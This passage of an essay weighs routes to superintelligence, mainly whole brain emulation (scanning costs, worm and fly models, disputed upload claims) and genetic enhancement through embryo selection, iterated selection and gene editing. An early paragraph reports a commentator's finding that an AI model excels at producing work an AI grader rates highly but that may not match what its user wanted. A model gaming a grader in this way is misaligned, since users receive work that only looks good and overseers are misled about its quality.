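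The same model has trouble with things that most office workers can do. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi writes that it can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted. He also finds it very good at producing work that an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be the work its user wanted. Training that rewards a score could well produce both faults, since a model can raise its score without learning what the score is meant to measure.

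Superintelligence requires excellence in practically every field, and such an uneven system might reach it in two ways. Its skills could carry over, so that a model trained on mathematics and code also became a better doctor or negotiator. Or it could become good enough at AI research to find new methods for training the abilities it lacked, as Chalmers suggested an extraordinary programmer might. Cunningham and colleagues allow for a less dramatic outcome, in which AI keeps getting better at optimising AI research benchmarks while its wider abilities lag behind.

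The second way runs into the problem of scoring again. An AI researcher that wanted to build a superhuman diplomat would have to be able to recognise good diplomacy. It could run a million simulated negotiations overnight, but the diplomat would learn from them only to the extent that the simulated governments resembled real ones. The researcher might have to wait ten years, as people do, to find out whether a real treaty had been a good one.

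## Copying a human brain into a computer

Whole brain emulation aims to copy a human brain into a computer. A developer who can't recognise good diplomacy will struggle to train an AI as a diplomat, but an exact enough copy of an experienced diplomat's brain would already have her skills. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) drew up a roadmap for emulation in *Whole Brain Emulation*, after a workshop in Oxford with experts in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing.

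Copying a brain into a computer involves scanning its structure, working out how each kind of neuron responds to its inputs and changes with experience, and running a model that combines the two. The model also needs a simulated body to supply sensations and carry out movements. Scanning at the resolution needed destroys the brain, but measuring how neurons respond requires a living one, and much of the difficulty comes from combining the two kinds of data.

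### Simulation and emulation

A simulation reproduces what a system does, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of that behavior. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on a woman's diary. The model could imitate her style and opinions, but if a friend asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make something up. An emulation of her brain would either recall the memory or report that she had none.

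An emulation may not need to copy every atom. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail, from large functional modules down to quantum interactions. At the fourth level, a model tracks when each neuron fires. The fifth adds the electrical currents within each cell, and the sixth adds chemical concentrations. In an informal workshop poll, most participants guessed that a level between the fourth and the sixth would be enough.

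Their guess depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, where small-scale events affect the larger pattern almost entirely through their averages. Physicists can predict how a laser beam grows and fades without following each atom, but they can't ignore the small swirls in turbulent water because those keep changing the large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation would be infeasible if the brain had no such separation at any scale. Brains work despite being noisy, which is one reason to expect some separation, since a model whose errors are smaller than the noise should behave as the original might have. But Zanichelli and colleagues still list which biological details matter as an unresolved question.

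### Scanning a brain

Researchers have made nearly all existing connectomes with electron microscopes. They photograph slices of brain tissue tens of nanometres thick, software traces the neurons through the images, and people correct its mistakes, such as merging two neurons into one. The images are grey and contain little chemical information, so researchers can't easily tell what kind of neuron they are looking at.

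Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue being studied. Light microscopes can't distinguish details smaller than about 200 nanometres, and many structures in the brain are 10 or 20 times smaller than that. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) describes how researchers soak tissue in a polymer like the absorbent material in nappies, which can swell it to 20 times its normal width. A detail 10 nanometres wide then measures 200, which is large enough for a light microscope to distinguish. Fluorescent dyes can also mark particular proteins. The research organisation E11 Bio uses this technique to give each neuron its own combination of coloured labels, so that software can tell neighbouring cells apart.

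Expansion microscopy has reached the necessary resolution in samples of mouse cortex, and other light-based systems have imaged whole mouse brains quickly but less sharply. To map a whole mouse brain this way, researchers would have to combine that resolution with that speed.

Proofreading, or correcting the software's mistakes, has been the most expensive part so far. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and that proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion. Google Research has since released PATHFINDER, an AI tool that Schons credits with reducing human proofreading about 80-fold. If it worked equally well on a whole mouse brain, proofreading would cost between $90 million and $260 million. Schons puts the cost of a first complete map of a mouse brain at $100 million in one place and in the low hundreds of millions in another. The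 second figure fits this calculation better.

A human brain has over a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse's. Most of the figures in this table come from *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a website that accompanies their report. The scan sizes are based on one byte for each point in a grid with 10-nanometre spacing. The full report's sizes are twice as large, which is what two bytes per point would give.

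| Brain | Neurons | Volume | Raw scan | Largest detailed map so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 0.04 mm³ | 40 terabytes | Whole brain |
| Mouse | 70 million | 420–460 mm³ | 0.5 million terabytes | 1 mm³, about 0.2% |
| Human | 86 billion | 1–1.5 million mm³ | 1–1.4 billion terabytes | 1 mm³, about 0.00007% |

Even the human fragment is mostly unchecked, since people have fully proofread only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

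The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron, and recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron. At $100 per neuron, a human connectome would cost $8.6 trillion. For the total to fall to a billion dollars, the cost per neuron would have to fall to about one cent. Schons multiplies his mouse estimate by a thousand and gets about $100 billion for the first human connectome. His optimistic budget for a complete human emulation is only tens of billions, so it requires scanning to become much cheaper than his extrapolation assumes.

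### The worm that nobody has emulated

The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons. Biologists published its wiring in 1986, after 15 years of work that included tracing neurons by hand on printed photographs with coloured pens. Forty years later, nobody has faithfully emulated its nervous system.

A wiring map shows which neurons connect, but to run a model, programmers also need to know whether each connection excites or inhibits the next cell, and how strongly and quickly. Biologists have measured these properties directly in only some of the worm's neurons. When Zhao and colleagues built BAAIWorm, a 2024 model with 136 neurons and a simulated body, they used an optimisation program to adjust the connections until the model's activity resembled recordings from real worms. The simulated worm crawls in a realistic zigzag. But Zanichelli and colleagues warn that recordings alone often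 can't determine a model's settings, so a different set of connection strengths might have matched the recordings equally well but gone wrong in a new situation.

Some of the worm's signals don't follow the wiring. Randi and colleagues activated neurons with light and measured the response in others, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often took routes that the map didn't predict, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with. The worm makes more than 300 of these chemicals, known as neuropeptides, and no existing model of the worm includes them. Up to half of the synaptic connections can also vary between two worms of the same age and sex, and the 1986 map combined parts of five animals.

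Critics often cite the worm as proof that emulation doesn't work. Schons answers that the worm is unusually hard to record because it keeps bending and its head swings nearly twice its own width every second. The best recordings cover about half its neurons for a few minutes. He is right that a small animal isn't necessarily easy to record, but a whole human brain would be harder still. Researchers can now record about a million cells 20 times a second. Recording all 86 billion human neurons 200 times a second would produce 860,000 times as much data, and researchers can't image most of those neurons with a microscope without removing tissue.

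The plan for larger brains is therefore to record neural activity in small animals, scan the same brains, learn to predict a neuron's behaviour from its shape and molecules, and apply those predictions to a scanned human brain. No one yet knows how to do this reliably. An early test should come from a larval zebrafish. A team from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded about 70,000 of its roughly 100,000 neurons and then scanned the same brain, and Schons expected the wiring map from that scan to be ready in 2026.

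### Has anyone uploaded a fruit fly?

The best evidence that a brain's wiring can reveal its function comes from the fruit fly. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues modelled more than 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses from an adult fly's brain. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge, and fires if the total reaches a threshold. They took the connections from a map of the fly's brain and used predictions of each neuron's signalling chemical to decide whether it excites or inhibits other neurons. They fitted only one number, the overall strength of a synapse. When they switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts.

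Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, report that 91% of the model's 164 predictions about feeding and grooming agreed with experiments. That is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, even though Shiu's team had used the feeding circuit to set it. But the model's neurons fire only when stimulated, while many real ones fire spontaneously, and the model leaves out direct electrical links between cells and most chemical signalling. Feeding and grooming are also fairly simple responses, for which fixed wiring probably matters most. The result is little evidence of whether a wiring map could reproduce a memory or a plan.

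In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is senior scientist, connected a model based on this work to a simulated fly body that walked, groomed and fed. Co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called it the first embodied whole-brain emulation to produce multiple behaviours (quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*). According to Carboncopies, a group that wants agreed standards for such claims, Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, seemed to confirm on social media that the company had uploaded a fly.

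Some of Eon's own advisers disagreed. Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, said he had advised the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* also quotes Andregg admitting that Eon couldn't trace the motor neurons because nobody had scanned the body. Eon's engineers therefore had to supply part of the link between brain and legs, and a viewer can't tell from the video how much of the walking comes from the copied wiring.

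Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her team connected a worm's wiring to a simulated fly body and used reinforcement learning to train the combination to walk, as The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models* reports. If a fly body can learn to walk with a worm's wiring, then walking alone doesn't show that someone has emulated a fly. Eon says its model relies on the fly's own circuits rather than on this kind of training, so Brunton's experiment doesn't refute the company's claim. But a convincing demonstration would have to show that the fly's behaviour gets worse when someone swaps or scrambles the wiring.

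A more complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons, set off another wave of demonstrations in September. Programmers connected it to video games, including Doom and the rhythm game Beat Saber. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined the code and concluded in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that nobody has uploaded a fly and that most of the demonstrations he could check lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber programmer acknowledged that his fly had trained too heavily on one song, couldn't play others and made little use of what it saw.

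### Synapses that never change

Most brain models have fixed synapses, so they can't learn. A real synapse grows stronger or weaker depending on how the cells on either side of it fire. Under one well-known rule, it strengthens if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens if the order is reversed. Brains also grow new connections and remove old ones. Schons counts these changes among the components any viable emulation must have, and says no existing model has all of these components.

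Researchers can't read learning rules from a scan, because a scan captures one moment and a learning rule describes how a synapse changes over time. To discover these rules, they would have to follow the same synapses in a living animal before and after it learned something, for every type of neuron that matters. Existing recordings last minutes or hours and mostly track how neurons fire, not how synapses change. For larval zebrafish, which can already learn to avoid places where they received electric shocks, Zanichelli and colleagues found no substantial data on changing synapses.

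A human emulation with fixed synapses might still hold a conversation, because a train of thought can last for a while as a pattern of activity. But it would forget the conversation once the pattern faded. It could keep written notes, as some people with amnesia do, but it could never get better at mathematics. That would remove most of the reasons to expect emulation to lead to superintelligence, including the centuries of research that a fast copy could otherwise do.

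Language models also have fixed weights while people use them, but their developers have a working learning rule, backpropagation, and can resume training at any time. Programmers could try backpropagation on a copied brain too. The copy might learn well, but it would no longer learn as the original did, and over time it would turn from a copy of a person into an AI with a brain-like starting point.

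On their website, Zanichelli and colleagues define a minimal brain emulation as one with nearly all the neurons, accurate wiring, several cell types and realistic timing. They don't require it to learn, whereas Sandberg and Bostrom required a "species generic" emulation to have the full human capacity to learn. Under the minimal definition, a company could announce a human emulation that was of almost no use for reaching superintelligence.

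### What one human copy would need

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human emulation would need 1 to 3 petabytes of memory (1,000 to 3,000 terabytes) and about 10¹⁹ operations per second. That speed is 10,000 times Carlsmith's best guess for a machine that only has to match a brain's abilities. The speed estimate is also shaky, because the full report gives a maximum of 4 million operations per second for each mouse neuron. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would need about 3.4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, nearly 30 times less. The memory estimate is more consistent with the full report, whose 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron gives a total of 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes.

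Moving data is a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. Schons calculates that one human emulation would need about 20,000 AI chips, which would spend most of their time waiting for signals from one another. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China ran 86 billion model neurons on 14,000 chips for about five minutes of brain time, which took around ten hours. At that speed, 1/120 of normal, an emulated scientist would take four months to live through one day. The experiment tested the computers and did not copy anyone's brain. The researchers guessed the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, and they gave each neuron only about 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number.

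The Colossus 2 data centre could perform enough operations for about 110 human emulations at normal speed. If it consisted of 1.1 million H100s, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, its memory could hold only about 30 to 90. Running one emulation a thousand times faster than a person would take about nine such data centres, even if the chips could also exchange signals a thousand times faster.

Fixed synapses would at least save memory, because copies that never learned could all share one stored set of connections, much as thousands of users share a single language model. If the copies learned different things, each would need its own set. With today's hardware, the first useful emulations would therefore be few, expensive and probably slower than people, though cheaper computers could change that.

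### The case for copying

The main attraction of this route, and the one Chalmers relied on, is that it doesn't require a theory of intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that programmers need only a database of the brain's parts and the local rules for how each part changes from moment to moment. They admit that researchers need some understanding to know which details to scan and how to test the result. That is still much less understanding than designing a mind from scratch would take.

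Researchers trying to emulate a brain also know that the design works, since human brains already do science, whereas AI developers can't be sure their current methods can reach the same abilities. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom added that emulation had a well-defined goal, while AI had no clear measure of how far away success was. That contrast has since weakened, because AI researchers now have many tests, though imperfect ones, and Zanichelli and colleagues complain that brain emulation lacks agreed standards for judging progress.

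A successful copy would also have the advantages Bostrom lists for digital minds, since it could be run faster, duplicated and edited. One scan of an outstanding chemist, for example, could produce a hundred chemists who needed no training.

The chemist example involves a copy of one particular person, but the first emulations may not be copies of individuals. Schons expects researchers to combine data from many brains into a generic human brain without anyone's memories or profession. It would still be an emulation, since its abilities would come from copied structure, but someone would have to educate it. Twenty years of upbringing at the Fudan model's speed would take 2,400 years. A generic emulation would also depend completely on the learning rules that researchers know least about, whereas a copied expert would start with her existing knowledge.

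### Would partial success produce AI first?

Bostrom raises a different doubt, that researchers who partly succeeded in emulating a brain would probably learn enough to build neuromorphic AI before anyone finished an emulation. The 2008 roadmap already listed AI among the uses for partial results. If Bostrom is right, work on emulation would lead to an AI superintelligence, and the narrow claim would be true even if the brain turned out to be the best guide to building one.

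His argument is strongest for learning rules. If neuroscientists discovered how the human cortex learns so much from so few examples, AI developers could apply the rule to an artificial network of any convenient shape and train it the same week. People trying to emulate a brain would still have to scan 86 billion neurons and set the properties of each one. Any other discovery that a complete emulation needs would also give AI developers a head start, provided it is useful by itself.

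Lappalainen and colleagues built a model of part of the fly's visual system that falls somewhere between an emulation and neuromorphic AI. They expanded the wiring of that part into a network of about 45,000 neurons, then trained the unknown connection strengths and neuron timings so that the network could detect motion in film clips. Because training supplied what they couldn't measure, they needed only a partial map. Many of the network's neurons came to respond as real ones do, including cells that prefer movement in one direction. The result doesn't show that brain wiring improves AI, since ordinary networks can detect motion too.

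The best reply to Bostrom comes from his own roadmap. If programmers can copy a brain without understanding it, they may finish the copy before they discover any principle worth using in AI. Biologists have had the worm's wiring since 1986, and today's leading AI models owe little or nothing to it. A brain's methods might also depend on its biology. A learning rule, for example, might work only in combination with dozens of cell types and hundreds of chemicals. Engineers would then gain little from a partial copy, and a complete copy could come before any AI based on the brain's methods.

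But copying a brain without understanding it looks less likely now than in 2008. Researchers can't record every neuron in a human brain, so they will have to predict how neurons behave from their structure, which requires knowing which biological details matter. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend working this out in worms, fish and flies before attempting a mammal. Neuromorphic engineers want the same knowledge, and they would have it years before anyone had scanned and run a human brain. Bostrom is therefore probably right that neuromorphic AI would come before brain emulation, although AI that borrows nothing new from the brain could arrive before either.

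The small-animal projects should show whether partial results are useful to AI. Researchers could build two networks of the same size, one with the wiring and learning rules of a fish or a mouse and the other with a standard design. They could then train both on the same limited data. If the brain-based network consistently learned more, AI developers would have a strong reason to adopt its methods without waiting for a complete emulation.

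## Raising human intelligence through genes

Genetic enhancement, like brain emulation, doesn't need a theory of intelligence. If researchers know which gene variants are more common in intelligent people, they can choose embryos that have more of them without knowing what those genes do in the brain. Most of this route's limits arise because it would produce a child rather than a program.

### Heritability and polygenic scores

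Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait within a population that comes from genetic differences between people. Researchers often estimate it by comparing identical twins, who have the same DNA, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the DNA that varies between people. If identical twins are much more alike in IQ than fraternal twins, genes are the most likely explanation. Most estimates of the heritability of IQ fall between 50% and 80%.

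The heritability of IQ is the share of the differences in IQ within a population that is due to genetic differences. A heritability of 60% therefore doesn't mean that genes supply 60 of a person's 100 IQ points. Heritability can change even if nobody's genes do. If every child went to an equally good school, it would rise, because schooling would no longer make people's IQs differ.

Thousands of common differences in people's DNA, called genetic variants, each shift IQ by a tiny amount. To find them, researchers read the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people who have taken a cognitive test and check which variants are slightly more common among high scorers. A polygenic score adds up the estimated effects of the variants a person carries.

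Researchers usually measure a score's accuracy by the share of a trait's variance it explains. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) used a score that explained 4.3% of the variance in IQ among young Greek men. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) put the best published result for cognitive abilities at 11%. Both figures are far below the heritability. Samples are still too small to measure so many tiny effects precisely, and the usual scans miss rare variants, which may matter a great deal. Twin studies may also overestimate heritability, in which case scores will never explain as much variance as those studies suggest.

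Those percentages come from unrelated people, but embryos from one couple are siblings. Siblings get their genes from the same two parents, so only about half of a score's variance lies between them. Embryo selection can't use the other half, which lies between families.

A score can also be less accurate within a family than across a population. A variant that happens to be common in a region with good schools would predict higher IQ across the country, but it couldn't predict which of two brothers at the same school will do better. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* adds that a child's score partly reflects the parents' genes, and so the kind of home they provide, which siblings also share. King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* points out that this loss of accuracy doesn't matter for most uses of a score, but it does for choosing an embryo.

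### The best of ten embryos

In an IVF cycle, doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body. A clinic can take a few cells from each embryo, read the DNA, calculate a score and implant the embryo that ranks highest. The expected gain over a randomly chosen embryo is

gain in IQ points = 15 × E(n) × √(r²/2)

The 15 converts standard deviations (SDs) into IQ points. E(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and SD 1. It is 1.16 for five draws, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand. r² is the share of variance that the score explains. It is halved because the embryos are siblings, and the square root converts variance back into an SD.

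If a score explains 10% of the variance in IQ, selecting the highest-scoring of ten embryos gives an expected gain of about 5 IQ points over choosing one at random (15 × 1.54 × √0.05), assuming the score keeps its accuracy when comparing siblings.

Karavani and colleagues checked this reasoning by simulating embryos from real people's DNA. With their weaker score, choosing the best of ten embryos gained about 3 points, and choosing the best of five, a typical number for one cycle, gained about 2.5. Much larger batches help little. Using an approximation, they estimated that even 1,000 embryos would give only 1.7 times the gain from ten. The exact expected maxima give a ratio of 2.1.

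They also looked at 28 large families whose children had already grown up, and asked what would have happened if the parents had chosen embryos by their genetic score for height. That score explained 24% of the variance in height, over five times the share of variance in IQ that the IQ score explained. Yet the child with the top height score was the tallest in only seven families, and was shorter than the sibling average in five.

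Any one couple therefore cannot count on the average gain. Karavani and colleagues considered a favourable case for IQ, in which the score explains 15% of the variance and, together with the parents' own IQs, captures all genetic influence. Parents with average IQs choosing among ten embryos could expect a child with an IQ of about 106, give or take 19 points. The chance of an IQ below 100 would still be about one in four.

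### How accurate the scores could become

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, calculated that selecting the best of ten embryos would gain about 11.5 IQ points. This is more than twice the 5 points above because they assumed near-complete knowledge of the genetic influences on IQ, which in the formula means a score that explains half of all the variance in IQ. The predicted IQs of sibling embryos then have an SD of 7.5 points, and 7.5 × 1.54 is about 11.5.

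It is disputed whether any score could do that. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, estimates that common variants can explain at least 33% of the variance, which would give 9 points. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev uses a large study of siblings to put the maximum for scores of the present kind at 14%, or about 6 points. He points out that when someone takes an IQ test twice, 30 days apart, the results differ by 8 points on average.

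Herasight, a company that screens embryos, claims that its genetic score predicts intelligence better than Gusev's ceiling seems to allow. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability*, a paper by its researchers, reports a correlation of about 0.45 between the score and general ability among siblings. At that correlation, the score explains about 20% of the variance, and choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would gain about 7 IQ points. The paper also reports that the score kept 88% of its effect when the researchers compared siblings.

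The 0.45 includes a correction for unreliable testing. Most of the siblings had taken a 13-question test that lasts a few minutes, and the uncorrected correlation with their results was 0.36, or about 13% of the variance. The correction is standard and makes sense here, since parents would be selecting for ability, not luck on a short test. But Gusev's 14% also comes from test results. If those tests were equally unreliable, the same correction would raise his ceiling to about 23%, and the two sides' disagreement would be smaller than the gap between their headline figures.

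A better reason for caution is that Herasight withheld the algorithm as a trade secret, which the journal's editor acknowledged prevents anyone outside the company from verifying the score's accuracy. One of three reviewers recommended rejecting the paper unless it included the details. Herasight's researchers did reach similar conclusions about siblings using a score built from public data, though Lin and colleagues found a larger drop within families. In African Americans, Herasight's score keeps only 66% of its effect.

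The table applies the formula to each estimate of what a score explains, or could one day explain.

| Share of IQ variance explained | Basis | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% | Score used by Karavani and colleagues | 2.6 points | 3.4 points | 5.5 points |
| 10% | Close to the best published scores | 3.9 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| 14% | Gusev's ceiling | 4.6 | 6.1 | 10.0 |
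| 20% | Herasight's claim | 5.5 | 7.3 | 11.9 |
| 33% | Branwen's estimate for common variants | 7.1 | 9.4 | 15.3 |
| 50% | Shulman and Bostrom's assumption | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

Few couples would get these gains in full. Some embryos have the wrong number of chromosomes, some don't survive freezing, and the top-ranked one may fail to implant. When Branwen included losses like these in a model based on two groups of patients, the gain from a 2016 score fell from 3 points in theory to 0.39 in one group and 0.68 in the other. Selecting for several traits at once also reduces the gain in each. By Karavani and colleagues' formula, giving equal weight to four unrelated traits halves it.

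Doctors remain wary of screening embryos even for disease. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* reports that professional societies consider the technique not ready for clinical use. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing*, a study of breast cancer scores, notes that nobody has fully tested such scores in embryos.

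Embryo selection may still be useful to parents, but it can't produce a superintelligence. Branwen expects its gains to stay below one standard deviation. Shulman and Bostrom thought its effects over 50 years would be "significant (but likely not drastic)", unless someone combined it with eggs and sperm grown from stem cells.

### Eggs from skin and generations in a dish

A laboratory could in principle convert a few skin cells into stem cells, multiply them and turn them into eggs. A couple could then choose among hundreds of embryos. Researchers have made mouse eggs this way and obtained live pups from them. By 2018 they had also made early precursors of human eggs, but in 2019 Karavani and colleagues judged that the technique was not close to use in human reproduction.

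The hardest part seems to be the epigenome, the chemical marks on DNA that help switch genes on and off. An embryo develops normally only if the egg and sperm carry the right pattern of marks. A skin cell has a different pattern, and nobody fully understands how to give a laboratory-grown human cell the right one. Benson-Tilsen calls this the main bottleneck in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*.

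If laboratories learned to make eggs and sperm from stem cells, they could repeat embryo selection over several generations. They would score a batch of embryos, take stem cells from the best ones, turn those into eggs and sperm, combine them into new embryos, and score those in turn. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* credits Carl Shulman with describing this method in its current form in 2009. The method would fit several generations into a fraction of the time one child takes to grow up.

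Repeated selection gains much more per embryo than selecting once from a larger batch, because each round starts with the embryos chosen in the last and reshuffles their genes. At Herasight's claimed accuracy, choosing one embryo from 100,000 would add about 21 points. Five rounds, each crossing the best embryos from two batches of ten, would use only 100 embryos and could add up to 37 points. The real gain would be lower, because the chosen embryos would become more alike, leaving less genetic variation to select from. Branwen guessed in 2016 that the method was more than ten years away and that the first optimised embryos would cost between $1 million and $100 million.

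### Choosing chromosomes and editing genes

Chromosome selection would involve choosing individual chromosomes instead of whole embryos. People have 23 pairs of chromosomes, and each parent passes on one from each pair, after the two swap some segments. An embryo with an excellent chromosome 3 may have a poor chromosome 7, so the good and bad effects mostly cancel out across a whole embryo. Choosing each chromosome separately avoids this and would therefore raise intelligence more than choosing the best of ten embryos.

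Choosing chromosomes could add about 26 IQ points, in line with Branwen's estimate of roughly two SDs. There are 46 choices to make, 23 from each parent, and taking the better of two chromosomes raises each one's score by 0.56 SDs on average. If every chromosome mattered equally, the total score would rise by 3.8 SDs. Multiplying that by 0.45 for Herasight's accuracy and by 15 IQ points per SD gives the estimate of 26 points. But laboratories can't read the DNA of a sperm or an egg without destroying it, or assemble the chosen chromosomes in a cell that can become a healthy child.

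Gene editing would change the variants directly, usually with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen sequence. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited, but he had targeted only one gene, to protect them against HIV. Raising IQ would take many edits. If each added a fifth of a point, a gain of 50 points would take 250 edits, and every cut risks damaging DNA elsewhere.

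Gene editing would also require knowing which variants affect intelligence, which embryo selection does not. People inherit neighbouring variants together, so a scan may pick out a variant that has no effect itself but sits next to one that affects the brain. That variant is still a good guide to which embryo to choose, but changing it would do nothing. For most of the variants in today's scores, nobody knows which neighbour is the cause.

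| Method | Achieved so far | Not yet achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among IVF embryos | Babies born after polygenic screening, since 2020 | Evidence of higher IQ in those children as adults |
| Eggs grown from stem cells | Live mice; early precursors of human eggs | A reliable method for human reproduction |
| Repeated selection in a laboratory | The main steps, in mice | Many selected generations in a row |
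| Chromosome selection | Simulations of the gain | A child with chosen chromosomes |
| Gene editing | Children born after edits to one gene | Hundreds of safe edits in one embryo |

Branwen also lists two more extreme options. Cloning the most able person available might give 3 to 4 SDs, because a clone would on average fall short of an exceptional original, but cloning could never go further. Building a whole genome chemically would allow any combination of variants, and he estimated that it would cost up to $1 billion.

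### Seven standard deviations

Benson-Tilsen wants to use these methods to produce many people seven standard deviations above the mean, because he believes that building advanced AI safely requires solving philosophical problems that are beyond anyone alive today. He stops at seven because he thinks going further would add unnecessary risk.

He assumes a score that explains about a ninth of the variance in IQ, which gives a correlation of one third, so raising the score by 10 SDs should raise IQ by 3.3 SDs, or 50 points. He thinks a proposed method that selects cells during meiosis, the division that makes eggs and sperm, could achieve this in a few months for roughly $100,000, if someone works out how to induce meiosis in cells that will keep growing in a dish.

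Fifty points is less than half of seven SDs. To gain all seven starting from average parents, the score would have to rise by 21 SDs at his accuracy, or by about 16 at Herasight's. The number of variants is probably not the limit. If a thousand equally important variants each came in two equally common forms, a person with only the better forms would be about 45 SDs above the mean.

It is much less certain that the effects would keep adding up. Researchers estimate them from people with ordinary mixtures of helpful and unhelpful variants, and within that range simple addition works fairly well. Nobody has observed a person with the helpful version of nearly every variant. Several variants might each help by making the brain grow slightly more connections, for example, but together produce far too many. Any prediction for seven SDs therefore extrapolates well beyond the data.

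Farm animals are the best evidence that selecting on additive effects can push a trait well outside its original range. Breeders have selected meat chickens until they grow several times as heavy as birds of the same age did in the 1950s. But as Karavani and colleagues point out, selection for growth and production has caused serious health problems in chickens and dairy cattle. Breeders also saw each generation grow up before they bred from it. A laboratory that ran a dozen generations in a dish could not fully test the results until it produced a child.

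One variant often affects several traits. Karavani and colleagues warn that the variants linked to higher IQ are also linked to a higher risk of autism and anorexia, though to a lower risk of most psychiatric disorders. Herasight's researchers found no substantial harm among siblings, and the siblings with higher scores had less heart and metabolic disease. That is reassuring for ordinary embryo selection, where the differences between siblings' scores are small, but it is weak evidence about a rise of 21 SDs. If each SD of the score increased the risk of some disorder by 10%, a study of siblings could easily miss it, but a rise of 21 SDs would make the risk more than seven times as high.

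Benson-Tilsen proposes selecting for health and sanity as well as intelligence. This should help with conditions for which good scores exist, but it can't protect against a problem that only appears far outside the normal range, because no scan could have detected it.

The scores also show patterns that nobody can fully explain. Gusev describes an analysis of British data in which variants associated with higher IQ in their carriers tended to be associated with lower IQ in the carriers' children, after adjusting for what the children had inherited (the correlation was −0.59). He suspects a hidden bias in the data rather than a real effect. But a company would be pushing the same scores to extremes before anyone had identified the bias.

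### Why evolution didn't do it already

A more general objection is known as Algernon's law, after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, whose surgically enhanced intelligence doesn't last. As Benson-Tilsen states it, if evolution could have made a change to the human brain and didn't, the change probably has no effect on reproductive success or reduces it. If intelligence helps people survive and have children, any easy way to increase it should already be common, and any way that remains should have a drawback.

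He lists several ways round this. Evolution removes harmful mutations slowly while new ones keep arriving, so everyone carries some that make the brain work slightly worse. A laboratory could select against them much more strongly than nature does. Some old disadvantages also no longer matter much. A brain that needed 20% more energy could have been fatal in a famine, but today its owner could eat more. People may also value traits that evolution doesn't favour, and accept lower fertility, for instance, in return for greater ability.

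Evolution may even have selected against intelligence above a certain level in the recent past. Better designs and materials, such as wires, also get around the law, but choosing among existing human genes cannot produce them.

If high scorers mainly carry fewer harmful mutations, they should also be healthier, whereas a hidden trade-off should make them worse off in some other way. Herasight's results on heart and metabolic disease favour the mutation explanation, at least within the normal range. But removing harmful mutations can raise intelligence only until none are left, and nobody knows how many SDs above the mean that point lies. Further gains would need variants that push brain development in an unusual direction, and Algernon's law would apply more strongly to them.

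### Twenty years and the law

Even with a perfect method, the children would take about twenty years to grow up. If the first were born in 2035, they would start work around 2055, and AI would keep advancing in the meantime. Editing genes in the brains of living adults would avoid the wait, but Benson-Tilsen expects it to have much weaker effects.

Waiting for children to grow up also slows the research. A cautious programme would begin with a moderate change, wait to see whether the children became healthy and able adults, and only then try a larger one, so three steps would take about 60 years. Benson-Tilsen argues that there is less need to wait because the billions of people already alive are natural experiments. This is a fair reply for changes of two or three SDs, but there are no natural experiments for a change of seven SDs, and skipping the wait would mean experimenting on a whole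 generation of children at once.

The law treats selection and editing differently. According to Karavani and colleagues' 2019 survey of the rules, much of Europe allowed embryo testing only when the risk of serious disease was high, and Israel and China did not permit it for traits such as IQ. The United States did not regulate it, so companies could sell it. *The new frontier in assisted reproduction* still contrasts Germany's cautious laws with the liberal American market.

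Editing faces much stricter limits. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison, and China has since made implanting edited embryos a crime. Since 2015, clauses in US spending laws have stopped the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. British law restricts fertility treatment to eggs and sperm from ovaries and testes, which rules out cells grown in a laboratory, and it forbids altering an embryo's nuclear DNA.

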